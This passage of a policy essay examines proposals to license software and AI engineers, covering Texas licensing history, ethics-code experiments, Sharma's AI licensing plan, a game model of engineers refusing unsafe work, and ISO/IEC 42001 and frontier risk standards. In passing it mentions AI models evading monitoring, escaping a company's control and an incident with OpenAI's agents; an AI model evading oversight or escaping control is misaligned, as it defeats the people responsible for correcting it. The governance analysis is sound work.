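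Few people in Texas took up the offer. In May 2002, the board's website listed 44 licensed engineers with software as their speciality. In *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing*, Kennedy and Vardi (2002) reported that licensing had "practically no effect, either positive or negative" and that no student had asked them about it. Both had been sceptical from the start, but the board's figure supports their assessment.

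In 2003 the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 277* narrowed the requirement further. The old exemption had not covered employees with final authority over the design of a product for the public, so a software company's chief designer could, at least on paper, have needed a licence. The bill removed that condition and added "computer software" to the list of exempt products. But it let the board require a PE's seal on certain manufactured products where public safety demanded it, which on a plain reading could include software. Unless the board did so, the chief designer no longer needed a licence, despite having the most power to stop an unsafe product and therefore being the most useful person to license.

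In 2006, the Texas board closed a route that had let experienced engineers skip the examinations, and software candidates then had to take one in another discipline. Supporters of licensing persisted, and a consortium that included the board, the IEEE Computer Society and the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) developed a national examination in software engineering. When it was first offered in April 2013, twelve people took it and six passed.

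NCEES, the national council of state licensing boards, announced in 2018 that it would drop the software engineering exam after the April 2019 sitting. The first five yearly sittings had attracted 81 candidates, about 16 a year. That figure leaves out the last two sittings, though it is often quoted as the final total. In April 2017, the software exam had 15 first-time takers, compared with 55 for naval architecture and marine engineering and 317 for chemical engineering, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018).

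### Why so few engineers applied

The simplest explanation is that hardly anyone needed the licence. Tim Miller, who ran examinations at NCEES, told NSPE that "it's tough to get people to take the exam" if state boards aren't regulating the profession. Need also seems to matter in older fields. In 2001 about 40 percent of civil engineers were licensed, but only 10 percent of electrical engineers, who less often serve the public directly or sign documents for the state. In Texas, exempt employees may put "engineer" on their business cards, so most programmers did not need the licence for the title either.

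The examinations deterred some people too. Miller noted that few software graduates were taking the fundamentals examination, and that those who didn't were unlikely to go on to the second one. IEEE-USA also describes the fundamentals examination as an obstacle for many competent software engineers. The lack of an agreed body of knowledge was a strong reason not to write an examination in 1999, but it probably mattered less by 2013, when a national examination existed and still drew few candidates.

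Hadley (2022), in *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States*, attributes the attempt's failure to limited interest outside Texas, broad exemptions and weak enforcement. Fourteen states had no industrial exemption for company programmers to rely on, yet the whole country produced only 81 candidates in five years. Boards in those states must either not have counted ordinary programming as engineering or not have enforced the law. Repealing the exemption would therefore not have been enough without a board willing to pursue large employers.

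Exemptions are only part of the explanation. The Texas exemption also covers oil and gas production, a major employer of chemical engineers, yet hundreds of chemical engineers sit their licensing examination every year. One likely reason is that oil companies hire outside engineering firms, whose work needs a licensed engineer's seal. Chemical engineering also has a long-established path from the degree to the licence, which software lacked.

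### Whether a code of ethics changes decisions

One argument for a profession is that its members share rules of conduct, which might influence them even without a licence. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested this in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience. Participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the company had strong ethical standards. The others read that its culture was built on the ACM code, saw a short version of the code and could open the full text.

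Each participant then faced 11 dilemmas, based partly on real questions that programmers had posted online. One resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made diesel cars run cleanly only during emissions tests. Participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the groups on any dilemma, among either the students or the professionals.

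The study was too small to rule out a useful effect. With about 50 professionals in each group, a test on a single dilemma would reliably detect only a gap of more than about 25 percentage points. The largest gap among the professionals was 21 points, on a question about intellectual property. Of those who had seen the code, 71 percent chose the first option, compared with 50 percent of the others. Earlier experiments in other fields had mixed results, and several found that codes reduced unethical choices.

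News stories may work better than codes of ethics. Nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards, and none of them had agreed to write the cheating software. Students who did not mention the scandal were significantly more willing to write the software. But knowledge of the scandal was not randomly assigned, and students who follow such news may be more cautious anyway.

Participants also risked nothing by ignoring the code. A PE who signs off a dangerous design can lose the right to practise, and an experiment with imaginary jobs can't measure the effect of that threat. The experiment by McNamara and colleagues does cast doubt on whether publishing a code, without licensing, would change behaviour.

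### What licensing does to quality, wages and entry

Economists have long worried that licences protect licence holders more than the public. Licensing requirements keep some people out of an occupation, which raises pay for those in it and prices for their customers. The requirements may also improve the quality of the work, so the net effect depends on how much customers value the improvement.

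Kleiner and Soltas (2023), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, estimated the costs and benefits of licensing by comparing occupations that some states license and others don't. Licensing raised average wages by 15 percent and hours per worker by 3 percent, but cut employment in the occupation by 29 percent, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *The negative value of a job license*. Customers appeared to value the licence, as they were willing to pay about $80 more for every $100 that licensing added to prices. Workers recovered only about 60 percent of the cost of the required training through higher wages. Overall, licensing reduced the total benefit that workers and customers drew from the occupation by about 12 percent, and workers bore 70 percent of the loss.

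We can learn little from these estimates about medicine, which every state licenses. They also measure quality by what customers will pay, which leaves out harm to anyone else. Counting that harm may not change much for barbers, but it could reverse the result for engineers whose mistakes can kill people other than their customers.

The estimated effects of licensing on engineers are much smaller. Hur, Kleiner and Wang (2018), in *The Influence of Licensing Engineers on Their Labor Market*, combined census survey data with state laws and found small, often statistically insignificant effects on wages and hours. They suggest that the regulation of engineers is too diffuse to have more influence. The exemptions plausibly explain the small effects, since a licence that most engineers don't need will not keep many people out. A stricter licence for software might have improved safety, but it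 would probably also have raised wages more and reduced the number of programmers.

Kleiner (2017), in *The influence of occupational licensing and regulation*, sees government certification as a cheaper alternative to licensing, because it tells customers who is qualified without shutting out everyone else. It suits services whose buyers bear most of the risk, but it offers little protection to a pedestrian hit by a car with faulty braking software, who had no part in choosing the engineer. Employers and programmers also largely ignored earlier voluntary certificates, according to Knight and Leveson.

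## The proposal to license AI engineers

The Texas licence attracted few programmers because nearly all of them could work without it. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, proposes a licence that people would need to build commercial AI products.

### Sharma's argument

Sharma starts from the claim that harm from AI begins with engineers' decisions. During the Covid-19 pandemic, developers rushed out hundreds of AI tools to diagnose the disease or predict its course. Researchers who examined 62 such models found none fit for clinical use, yet hospitals had already begun using similar tools. Sharma blames bad data and basic mistakes in training and testing, which she calls technical errors.

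Ethical errors can occur even in a system that works as designed. COMPAS, an algorithm that American courts used in setting bail and sentences, scored defendants on their risk of reoffending. A high score meant much the same risk whatever the defendant's race. But among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were more than twice as likely to have received a high score. Researchers showed that no design could treat the races alike on both measures, so somebody had to choose between them. Sharma points out that engineers are making such choices without any training in how to make them.

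This premise fits diagnostic tools better than frontier models. A competent statistician could have told the makers of the Covid tools what was wrong. But nobody yet has a reliable method for training a model that will never do what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July 2026, so a licence can't certify that an engineer knows how to train one.

Sharma also argues that engineers who recognize the risks still defer to their employers. Google built a system that could identify strangers from a photograph but judged it too dangerous to release. Clearview AI, a start-up whose founder had little expertise in AI, then built and sold a similar system using free code and published research. Sharma concludes that the public's safety depends on the least careful company. She thinks the same thing happened with chatbots after ChatGPT appeared in 2022, when companies that had held theirs back came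 under pressure to release them.

She doesn't expect governments or courts to fix this alone. Governments rewrite their rules too slowly, listen too much to the largest companies and can't match the industry's salaries. Someone who sues in an American court must show a concrete injury and trace it to the defendant, which is hard when the injury is a biased decision by a system that nobody can explain. Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for what other people post, may block some of the remaining cases.

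That leaves the engineers, who understand the technology and work on it from the start. Sharma would make them answerable to the public and give them grounds to disobey their employers. The argument for their expertise is strong, but they aren't necessarily impartial. Many at frontier developers own shares in the company, so they profit from a release too.

### How the licence would work

Sharma would begin with university courses, since few AI degrees require students to learn about safety, security or ethics. Congress would then create a federal licensing board of engineers and lay members to decide what work needs a licence. Training a model would need one, but she leaves the board to decide about compiling the data and testing the finished model. Academic researchers, open-source contributors and engineers in research labs would not need a licence. She compares the lab engineers to medical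 researchers who don't treat patients.

The board and professional associations would write detailed technical and ethical standards. These would be modeled on the manual that American psychiatrists use for diagnosis, which thousands of experts spent six years preparing. AI engineers would have to work much faster because the technology changes so quickly; six years ago, OpenAI's best model was GPT-3.

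An engineer who broke the standards could be fined, be required to take training, or have their licence suspended or revoked. Injured people could also sue for malpractice. In a malpractice case, the jury decides whether the defendant followed the profession's accepted practice, as other professionals describe it in court, rather than whether the defendant took reasonable care, which is the test in an ordinary negligence case. This "customary care" standard protects someone who followed a respectable minority view. Sharma expects employers to pay for the engineers' insurance, as hospitals do for doctors, and therefore to avoid putting them in risky positions.

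For large teams, Sharma wants whoever gives final approval to an AI product to be responsible for all of it, from the training data to the safety tests. She takes this rule from the aftermath of a 1981 walkway collapse at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, which killed 114 people. The project's main engineer argued that each engineer answered only for their own part of the work, but the American Society of Civil Engineers held the engineer whose seal approved the final design responsible for the whole structure.

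A licensed engineer could also refuse an order that broke the profession's standards. For example, if those standards prohibited the open release of highly capable models, Meta could not force its engineers to release one openly.

### Who would control the profession

Sharma accepts that professions often protect their own members. American cosmetologists, for example, need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. She describes three ways doctors have let the public down. They encouraged state legislatures to write medical standards into law, where the standards went out of date and patients could no longer challenge them. Their licensing boards have too little money and staff to discipline bad doctors. Doctors who control those boards have also kept other health workers from doing tasks they could do safely.

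As remedies, she proposes a well-funded board with open disciplinary procedures and at least half its members from outside the profession, and action under competition law if the board shuts out newcomers without good reason. She also suggests giving enforcement to a separate agency such as the Federal Trade Commission, just as the Securities and Exchange Commission enforces accounting standards.

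These precautions are sensible, but they depend on the institutions she criticises. If federal officials are too poorly informed and too close to the industry to regulate AI companies, they will have similar trouble supervising a profession whose members mostly work for those companies. The proposal therefore adds a check to government regulation but can't replace it. Sharma says that regulation and lawsuits are insufficient "on their own", which describes her position better than her harsher remarks about government do.

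### Why a lone refusal fails

A licensed engineer's ability to refuse work depends on what other engineers would do. Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai (2021), in *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development*, describe developers who asked them at conferences whether to risk their jobs over work they considered unethical. In a typical case, a developer notices that a hiring tool discriminates against minorities, tells the managers, and learns that the company can find another developer.

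In a simple game that illustrates the problem, a company orders an engineer to prepare a harmful release. The engineer values stopping the release at b, losing the job at −c, and obeying at 0.

| | Someone else will do the work | Nobody else will do it |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer refuses | −c (the engineer loses the job and the release goes ahead) | b (the release stops and the engineer keeps the job) |
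| The engineer obeys | 0 | 0 |

An engineer who expects others to obey their employer should obey too, because refusing would achieve nothing, but one who expects everyone to refuse should also refuse. Both patterns are stable, so a group can keep obeying even if every member would prefer that they all refused. Strümke and her co-authors think that a shared code, with a compulsory licence for anyone who develops medium- or high-risk AI, would move engineers from obeying to refusing. An employer would gain little by dismissing an engineer who refused, because any replacement would have to follow the same code.

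The code has to bind nearly every engineer to make refusing worthwhile. Let Q be the probability that nobody replaces an engineer who refuses, b the value to the engineer of stopping the release, and c the harm to the engineer of losing the job. Refusing is worthwhile if Qb > (1 − Q)c, or equivalently if Q > c/(b + c). If c is four times b, Q must exceed 0.8. Suppose the company can approach 20 possible replacements who decide independently. If each has a 99 percent chance of refusing, the chance that they all refuse is 82 percent, just above the threshold. If each has a 95 percent chance, it falls to 36 percent.

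The company can also offer an engineer a bonus to obey when everyone else refuses. If the bonus, g, is worth more to the engineer than stopping the release, b, the engineer gains by obeying. A code alone won't prevent this. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) cites a review of many studies which found that codes reduce unethical behaviour only when organisations enforce them and make them part of their culture. A licence might deter the engineer. If obeying carries a chance q of losing a licence worth L, the engineer does better to refuse when qL is greater than g − b.

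Strümke and colleagues also hope that a code would end the race between companies, because no company could find engineers willing to cut corners. This would require a code in every country with serious competitors, since a licence in the United States would not stop engineers in China from doing the work.

A more immediate difficulty is that AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies, so when engineers refuse a task, their company can increasingly give it to a model. This will make it harder for engineers to stop a release by refusing to work on it. They could still stop one by refusing to sign off on it, if the law required a licensed human's signature.

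### A licence for the person who signs

Ní Fhaoláin and Hines (2020), of University College Dublin, proposed such a requirement before Sharma wrote. In *Could regulating the creators deliver trustworthy AI?*, they suggested a regulated profession of "AI Architects" who would certify AI products much as chartered civil engineers certify their work. NiFhaolain, Hines and Nallur (2023) worked out the details in *Statutory Professions in AI governance and their consequences for explainable AI*.

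Under the proposal, legislation would require an AI Architect to sign off certain systems during development and again before use, and to oversee any substantial later change. Most programmers would not need a licence. The Architect would check the data, keep up with good practice and explain the system's decisions to the people affected. The Architect's professional duties would override the employer's instructions, as an in-house solicitor's do. An Architect dismissed for carrying out those duties could claim wrongful dismissal. In the game, this protection lowers c, the cost of refusing, so an engineer could be better off refusing even when a colleague might give in.

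Architects would also carry professional indemnity insurance, which pays people harmed by a professional's mistakes. NiFhaolain and colleagues found that Ireland regulates 229 professions and requires this insurance for 69 of them, all in work that affects people's health, safety or rights. They argue that AI affects all three.

Licensing only the signatory avoids a problem Canada has run into. Every Canadian province and territory reserves the title "software engineer" for licensed engineers, but regulators have struggled to separate software engineering from ordinary software development, which anyone may do. A law that requires a signature on a particular document doesn't have to define who counts as an engineer. This makes the Irish proposal more practical than Sharma's for a frontier developer, although her rule about final approval is similar.

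### Whom an AI engineer would serve

Mittelstadt doubts that the AI field can copy medicine. Doctors and patients want broadly the same thing, and the law obliges doctors to put their patients' interests first. An AI developer has no equivalent of a patient and works for a company whose customers may use the product on other people, such as job applicants or suspects. These groups often want different things. Mittelstadt adds that AI developers come from many disciplines with no common professional history, rarely see the people their work affects, and can seldom trace a fault to one person's decision.

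AI engineers don't have patients as doctors do, but they could still owe the public a duty similar to that of civil engineers. When a city pays for a bridge, the city is the engineer's client, but the engineer must also protect drivers who have no contract with anyone involved.

The lack of common aims is a harder objection to answer. Everyone agrees that a bridge should stand up, but AI engineers disagree about whether publishing a powerful model's weights spreads its benefits or helps criminals, and about whether anyone should be building more capable models at all. A profession could enforce rules on which its members largely agree, such as a ban on hiding test results, long before it could settle those disputes. A ban on open releases, which is Sharma's example, would probably be the last rule it adopted.

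Mittelstadt recommends licensing developers of high-risk systems, perhaps starting with those who make products for the public sector, such as facial recognition for the police. He objects to relying on good principles without sanctions, and to blaming individuals for failures that begin with a company's business model.

### What counts as accepted practice

A malpractice standard needs an accepted practice to compare the defendant's conduct with. Bryan Choi, a law professor who has written widely on software liability, argues in *AI Malpractice* (2024) that unsettled practice is a reason to judge people by professional custom, because a jury would otherwise have to choose among methods that experts still dispute. Sharma almost reverses this argument by describing Choi as sceptical of a malpractice standard for AI because the field is young and lacks consensus.

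Choi thinks courts should defer to custom only if two other conditions also hold: even competent work sometimes causes serious harm, and society can't do without the service. Surgery meets both conditions. In 2024 he thought AI met only the first. He compared it to early aviation, which American legal scholars still classed as "ultrahazardous" in 1938, partly because flying was not yet a common or essential way to travel. Airlines and aircraft makers had to pay for crash damage however careful they had been. Choi would apply the same rule, called strict liability, to AI for now.

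This objection is weaker in 2026 because people rely on AI much more than they did when Choi wrote his article. But relying on existing models doesn't make the next, more dangerous one essential. Courts could reasonably hold a company strictly liable for harm from a new frontier model while judging the engineers who maintain an old one by professional custom. Rebecca Crootof, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, also suggests that courts could use different standards for different decisions.

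Crootof raises a more serious problem for Sharma. Under ordinary negligence law, a jury could find that OpenAI should have done more to prevent foreseeable misuse of ChatGPT, or should not have released it so widely. Under a customary standard, OpenAI could reply that it already does more than most of its competitors, and carelessness common to the whole industry would be excused. Sharma answers that the profession would raise its standards first. A legislature that introduced the malpractice standard before the profession had adopted strict standards would therefore mainly protect the companies.

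The two law professors also disagree about whether courts would apply a professional standard to AI engineers before they are licensed. Sharma says they won't. Choi replies that courts judged doctors by professional custom before medicine had much formal training or discipline. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024), he adds that insurers did not yet sell malpractice cover for AI developers and would have to guess at the price. For frontier models, the largest losses could exceed any policy an individual might hold. The threat of losing a licence may still deter an engineer, but only the company or a government could compensate the victims of a catastrophe.

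### Inside a frontier developer

The most obvious objection is that companies, not engineers, decide what to build and when to release it. In *Setting a Higher Bar*, an earlier version of her proposal, Sharma (2023) answers with the example of a hospital. Its board sets the budget and its managers hire the staff, but they can't cut costs so far that doctors would have to commit malpractice. The comparison works only because a hospital can't lawfully treat patients without doctors. An AI company would be in the same position only if the law required a licensed engineer's approval to go ahead, and closed the exemption for companies' own employees that undermined licensing in Texas.

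Deciding who needs a licence would be difficult. Research scientists design the training methods, other engineers run the data centres, contractors prepare data, and separate teams test the model. Managers set the deadlines, and AI systems write most of the code. Licensing all of these people would cover thousands of employees whose individual decisions rarely determine whether a model is safe. It would also leave out the AI systems, which a licensing board could not discipline.

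The people who approve each step of development are better candidates for licensing than engineers in general. At Anthropic, they would include the Responsible Scaling Officer, a role that the company created and can abolish. If the law required that officer to hold a licence and personally approve each step, the officer would have a veto. The same requirement would give Meta and xAI, each controlled by one shareholder, a check that their boards can't provide.

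No signatory could honestly certify that a frontier model is safe, and none could review every line of code that AI has written. If either were required, the Hyatt rule would lead careful engineers to refuse to sign anything, leaving careless ones to sign. It would be more practical to ask for statements that a competent person can verify.

| Step | What the engineer would certify | A reason to refuse |
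|---|---|---|
| Training begins | The company has secured the model's weights and planned its tests | Known weaknesses would let a thief copy the weights |
| Staff start using the model | The company has tested how the model behaves on its internal systems | The model evaded monitoring and nobody has dealt with the cause |
| The public gets access | The published results are complete and describe the version on offer | Managers left out a bad result or changed the model after the tests |
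| The company publishes the weights | Testers removed the safeguards and measured what the model could then do | The tests covered only the protected version |

The first two rows would require changing Sharma's plan. Her exemption for research labs makes sense for a university, but a frontier developer could describe nearly everything it does before a public release as research. The exemption would then cover internal use, where a model could help build its successor or escape the company's control.

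If an engineer refused to sign, a company could also look for another who would. A law could make this harder by requiring the company to report every refusal to the licensing board and to show the first engineer's reasons to the second. Disciplining engineers would still be awkward in such a small profession, because the experts best able to judge a signatory would mostly be that person's colleagues or work for direct competitors.

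### The resignations of 2026

Employees of frontier developers can already object, and some did so in autumn 2026 by resigning. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

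Coxon's resignation contributed to a surge of public attention to the risks of AI, but neither man's company needed his signature to carry on. Robinson's case is especially relevant because the person in charge of safety reports is an obvious choice for a licensed signatory. With a licence and protection from dismissal, someone in that job could refuse to approve a report and stay, keeping the influence over later reports that they would lose by resigning.

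Resignations may even make later refusals less likely. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged staff who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. If they do, the people who remain will on average be more willing to carry out a risky order. In the game, someone else is then more likely to step in when an engineer refuses.

Unlicensed employees who stay at a company can sometimes change its decisions. OpenAI stopped the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September after its researchers raised concerns, though its managers were free to ignore them. OpenAI's staff also forced the return of Sam Altman in 2023 by threatening to leave together, which corresponds to the right-hand column of the game. However, they did so to restore a chief executive, so engineers who act together don't always favour caution.

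A licence would not have settled the disagreement behind Coxon's departure. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 percent but judged current models to be low-risk. If experts consider both views respectable, an engineer who approved a release on Hubinger's reasoning would not be committing malpractice. Professional discipline would be much more likely to catch an engineer who hid a test result than one who was sincerely too optimistic.

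### Existing certificates and the NSPE's position

The personal certificates now on offer are voluntary, and most are for people who oversee AI rather than those who build it.

| Certificate | Issuer | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP) | IAPP, an association of privacy professionals | Laws, standards and company policies for developing and using AI |
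| Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) | ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security managers | Auditing AI systems, for people who already hold an auditing credential |
| Advanced in AI Security Management (AAISM) | ISACA | Managing the security risks of AI, for people who already hold a security credential |
| CertifAIEd | IEEE, the engineering society | Assessing AI systems for transparency, accountability, privacy and bias |

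None of these certificates tests whether someone can train a frontier model or measure its dangerous capabilities, and no frontier developer is known to require its engineers to hold one. Someone with an AIGP certificate may understand a company's legal duties very well, but the certificate doesn't give them the power to stop a release, and they have no licence to lose if they approve one. The certificates could supply part of a future examination, particularly for auditors, but they do little to create the profession that Sharma wants.

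The National Society of Professional Engineers, which helped to develop the failed software examination, says that people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI systems that directly affect public safety should meet the same licensing standards as professional engineers. It wants other technical staff on these projects to follow the same ethical rules. It also calls for testing and monitoring to continue after launch, with as much care taken over upgrades as over the original system.

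The society represents licensed engineers, who would gain work and status from such a rule. Its position also fits some kinds of AI much better than others. Software that controls a power station has a direct impact on public safety. A general-purpose model may have no such impact until a customer connects it to the power station, and the engineers who trained it may know nothing about how the customer is using it. Such a law could therefore cover the customer's engineers but not the frontier developer's, unless it also took into account what a model could do if misused.

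## Technical standards and the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

An engineer who refuses to sign off on a model needs an agreed practice to cite. Technical standards written by committees are the closest thing AI companies have to a building code. Companies can already be certified to one of them, ISO/IEC 42001, and Anthropic holds that certificate.

### How a committee makes a standard

*The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026), a presentation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes standards, which need consensus, from the many voluntary guidelines on AI that government agencies publish. Consensus means that no important party maintains its opposition, even if not everyone agrees.

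Most international work on AI standards happens in SC 42, a committee that ISO shares with the IEC, its counterpart for electrical technology. The committee's voting members are countries with one vote each, so the United States and China, where nearly all frontier developers are based, have two votes between them.

According to the AI Standards Hub, a British information service, someone first has to show that a new standard is needed. A working group of experts then writes a draft, which the committee discusses and revises. When the draft is ready, ISO gives its national members three months to vote on it. The draft passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating countries are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against.

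Suppose 30 participating countries vote, 21 for and 9 against. The draft meets the first condition with 70 percent in favour but fails the second, because 30 percent of the votes are against it. It would pass if six countries from outside the committee also voted in favour, since the opposing share would then be exactly a quarter. A fairly small group of countries can therefore delay a standard until the others make concessions.

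An older ISO planning guide allows three years to develop a standard by default and two on an accelerated track. ISO normally reviews a finished standard every five years.

The American position in SC 42 comes from a committee of INCITS, a US information technology standards body. According to INCITS's *AI*, the committee's chair runs a company called CertientAI, and the other officers come from Google, Accenture and Microsoft. Most of the members on a 2024 list, INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence*, are companies, including Apple, Nvidia, John Deere and Visa. The list also includes the National Security Agency, the Food and Drug Administration, two universities and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit. Companies know the technology best and can afford to send staff to years of meetings. They also have to work under the resulting standards, which gives them a reason to keep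 the requirements light.

A smaller group of countries could work faster. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares SC 42 with a group limited to the countries that signed a declaration on AI safety in Seoul in 2024. It rates the smaller group high on speed and expertise but low on legitimacy, and suggests using it to set safety thresholds. But countries outside the group, including China, would have little reason to adopt thresholds they had no part in setting.

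### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures through which an organisation runs its work on AI. Senior managers must adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems and their possible effects on people, decide how to address both, keep records, audit itself and correct problems. An annex lists 38 controls, covering matters such as data quality and the reporting of concerns, and the organisation must justify leaving any of them out.

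ISO/IEC 42001 applies equally to a bank that buys a chatbot and to the company that trained it. It does not set a maximum level of risk for organisations or prohibit any model capability.

A certification body checks compliance in two visits. Its auditors first read the organisation's documents to see whether the management system exists on paper, then interview staff and examine records to see whether people follow it. The certificate lasts three years, with shorter surveillance audits in the first and second years. The organisation pays for the audits, but a certification body may not audit a system it recently helped to design.

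ISO/IEC 42006, which followed in 2025, sets requirements for the certification bodies themselves. In addition to the general rules for such bodies, it requires audit teams to understand AI and its particular risks, and explains how to calculate the time an audit needs. Accreditation bodies can check certifiers against it. BSI (2026), a large certifier, has accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 from American, British and Dutch bodies. This system makes it harder to sell worthless certificates, but the bodies at each level check the competence of those below them and do not test AI models.

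Anthropic and Amazon, both at or near the frontier, have obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Anthropic (2025) announced accredited certification for its AI management system in January. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had received a certificate two months earlier for four named services and says it passed its first surveillance audit in November 2025 with no findings. One of the four, Bedrock, gives customers access to models from several developers. The certificate covers how Amazon runs Bedrock, but not how the other companies trained their models.

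### Why a certified company can release a dangerous model

Suppose a certified developer has a rule that staff must ask every new model 200 questions about making pathogens and send the results to a release committee. A new model answers 180 of them correctly. The committee meets, records why it considers the risk acceptable, and approves the release. An auditor who compares the records with the rule will find nothing wrong. If the same company releases a harmless translation model without holding the meeting, the auditor will report a fault.

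The auditor could object if the company had no method for judging risks or had ignored its own limits. This check has some value because a company without procedures is more likely to overlook a danger. But the company chooses the questions and decides what score is too high.

Anthropic had held its certificate for 15 months when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, so the auditors who recommended the certificate could not have examined that model. A later surveillance audit could establish whether Anthropic had followed its procedures in deciding to restrict access, but not whether the decision was right. A buyer can reasonably ask for the certificate to check that a supplier manages AI in an orderly way, but a government needs different evidence to judge whether a model is safe to release.

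### What company frameworks and risk standards lack

The companies' own safety frameworks come closer to supplying that evidence. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Oxford and a dozen or so other institutions, compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with the methods that older industries use. It sets the frameworks against ISO 31000, the general standard for managing risk, and ISO/IEC 23894, which applies that standard to AI. It also draws on ISO/IEC Guide 51, on safety, and ISO 14971, on medical devices. It makes little use of ISO/IEC 42001 because managing risk is only one part of the management system that standard covers.

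The frameworks were weakest on risk criteria, which define how much risk is acceptable. In aviation, a failure that would prevent a safe landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. AI companies mostly describe a capability that would worry them, such as giving substantial help to someone building a biological weapon. They seldom explain why they drew the line there, or how likely and severe the resulting harm would be. Anthropic gave one of the clearest explanations when it said it had loosely modelled its levels on the US government's rules for handling dangerous pathogens, but this doesn't explain why any of the risks is acceptable. It is also hard to tell whether "high" for cyberattacks and "high" for biology mean similar amounts of risk, even within one company.

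The companies also tended to start from a fixed list of dangers. Under ISO 31000, an organisation has to search for risks, looking at their sources, the events they could lead to, the people affected and the limits of its own knowledge. Most of the frameworks described no such search, though Meta mentioned workshops with outside experts to find new threats. Ziosi and colleagues could judge only what the companies had published, and they acknowledge that some of the missing reasoning may exist internally, where outsiders can't check it. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.

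The frameworks were more advanced than the general standards on some points. Several companies run quick tests for early signs of a dangerous capability and investigate further if they find any, a practice that the general standards rarely mention. Google gives its models additional tools during testing to estimate what customers might later build with them. Some frameworks provide for testing by outsiders and for reporting serious incidents, neither of which the general standards cover well. The standards also assume that a company can state its product's intended use, which is possible for an insulin pump but not for a model that people use for tax returns, letters and computer code.

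Each approach mostly supplies what the other lacks, so a frontier standard could combine the companies' tests with the older industries' requirement to explain what the results mean for the chance of harm. Explaining this is much harder than running the tests. Aircraft makers can estimate rare failures from decades of accident records, but nobody has comparable records for a kind of catastrophe that has never happened.

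### The open problems

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists the problems such a standard would have to resolve. It sorts them into three types: scientists disagree, frontier AI practice clashes with established risk management, or everyone agrees on what to do but companies don't do it well. Of the ten problems it lists under planning, the first stage of managing risk, it classes five as clashes, five as poor implementation and none as scientific disagreements. A committee could therefore make progress on planning without waiting for scientists to agree.

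Four of the ten concern the scope of an assessment. Companies seldom list a model's foreseeable misuses systematically. Nobody has settled where one company's responsibility ends when a second company retrains its model and a third builds it into a product. Sorting systems into categories helps less when one model fits several categories and developers can exploit the boundaries. Companies also lack good ways to consult the people a model affects and to act on what they hear.

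Another problem is that many developers now judge a model by its marginal risk, meaning how much danger it adds to what already exists. They use different baselines, including a competitor's model, their own previous one or what people can do without AI. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk could gradually rise while every company believes it has added very little. If each developer's rule allowed a model up to 10 percent riskier than the most dangerous one already on sale, ten such releases could raise the risk to about 2.6 times its starting level (1.1¹⁰) without anyone breaking the rule.

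European transport regulation requires a new system to be at least as safe as the best existing one, so the permitted risk can't rise. Britain's nuclear regulator instead uses fixed limits. It treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant each year as unacceptable, and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. A frontier standard could at least require every company to use the same baseline and to report the total risk as well as the increase over it. This would be useful even with very rough estimates, because it would stop companies from using each other's releases as an excuse.

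### The American frontier standard

Work on a standard specifically for frontier AI began in the United States in 2026. The project, INCITS 594, is to produce a framework for managing the risks unique to the most advanced general-purpose systems, from identifying a risk to dealing with it. These risks include help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. INCITS dated its project page 14 May, and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits INCITS, invited participants on 16 June in *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026).

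ANSI invited people from industry, government, universities and civil society to join. Speakers from Microsoft, NIST and the University of California, Berkeley discussed the project at a conference session in July. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, moderated the session. The conference programme, ANSI's *Accelerating the Digital Economy through AI and Quantum* (2026), describes the framework as drawing on the risk management processes that leading developers have published. This is a practical starting point, but the risk is that the committee will standardise what the companies already do, including the unexplained thresholds that the Oxford comparison criticised.

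The programme also calls the framework "newly approved", but the approval appears to have been for the project, not a finished text. ANSI has given no completion date, and its July report on the conference mentions no draft. At ISO's usual pace, a project that began in May 2026 would finish between mid-2028 and mid-2029. A national standard could come sooner because it doesn't need other countries' votes, but it would have less influence on developers in China.

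### Shared practice outside the committees

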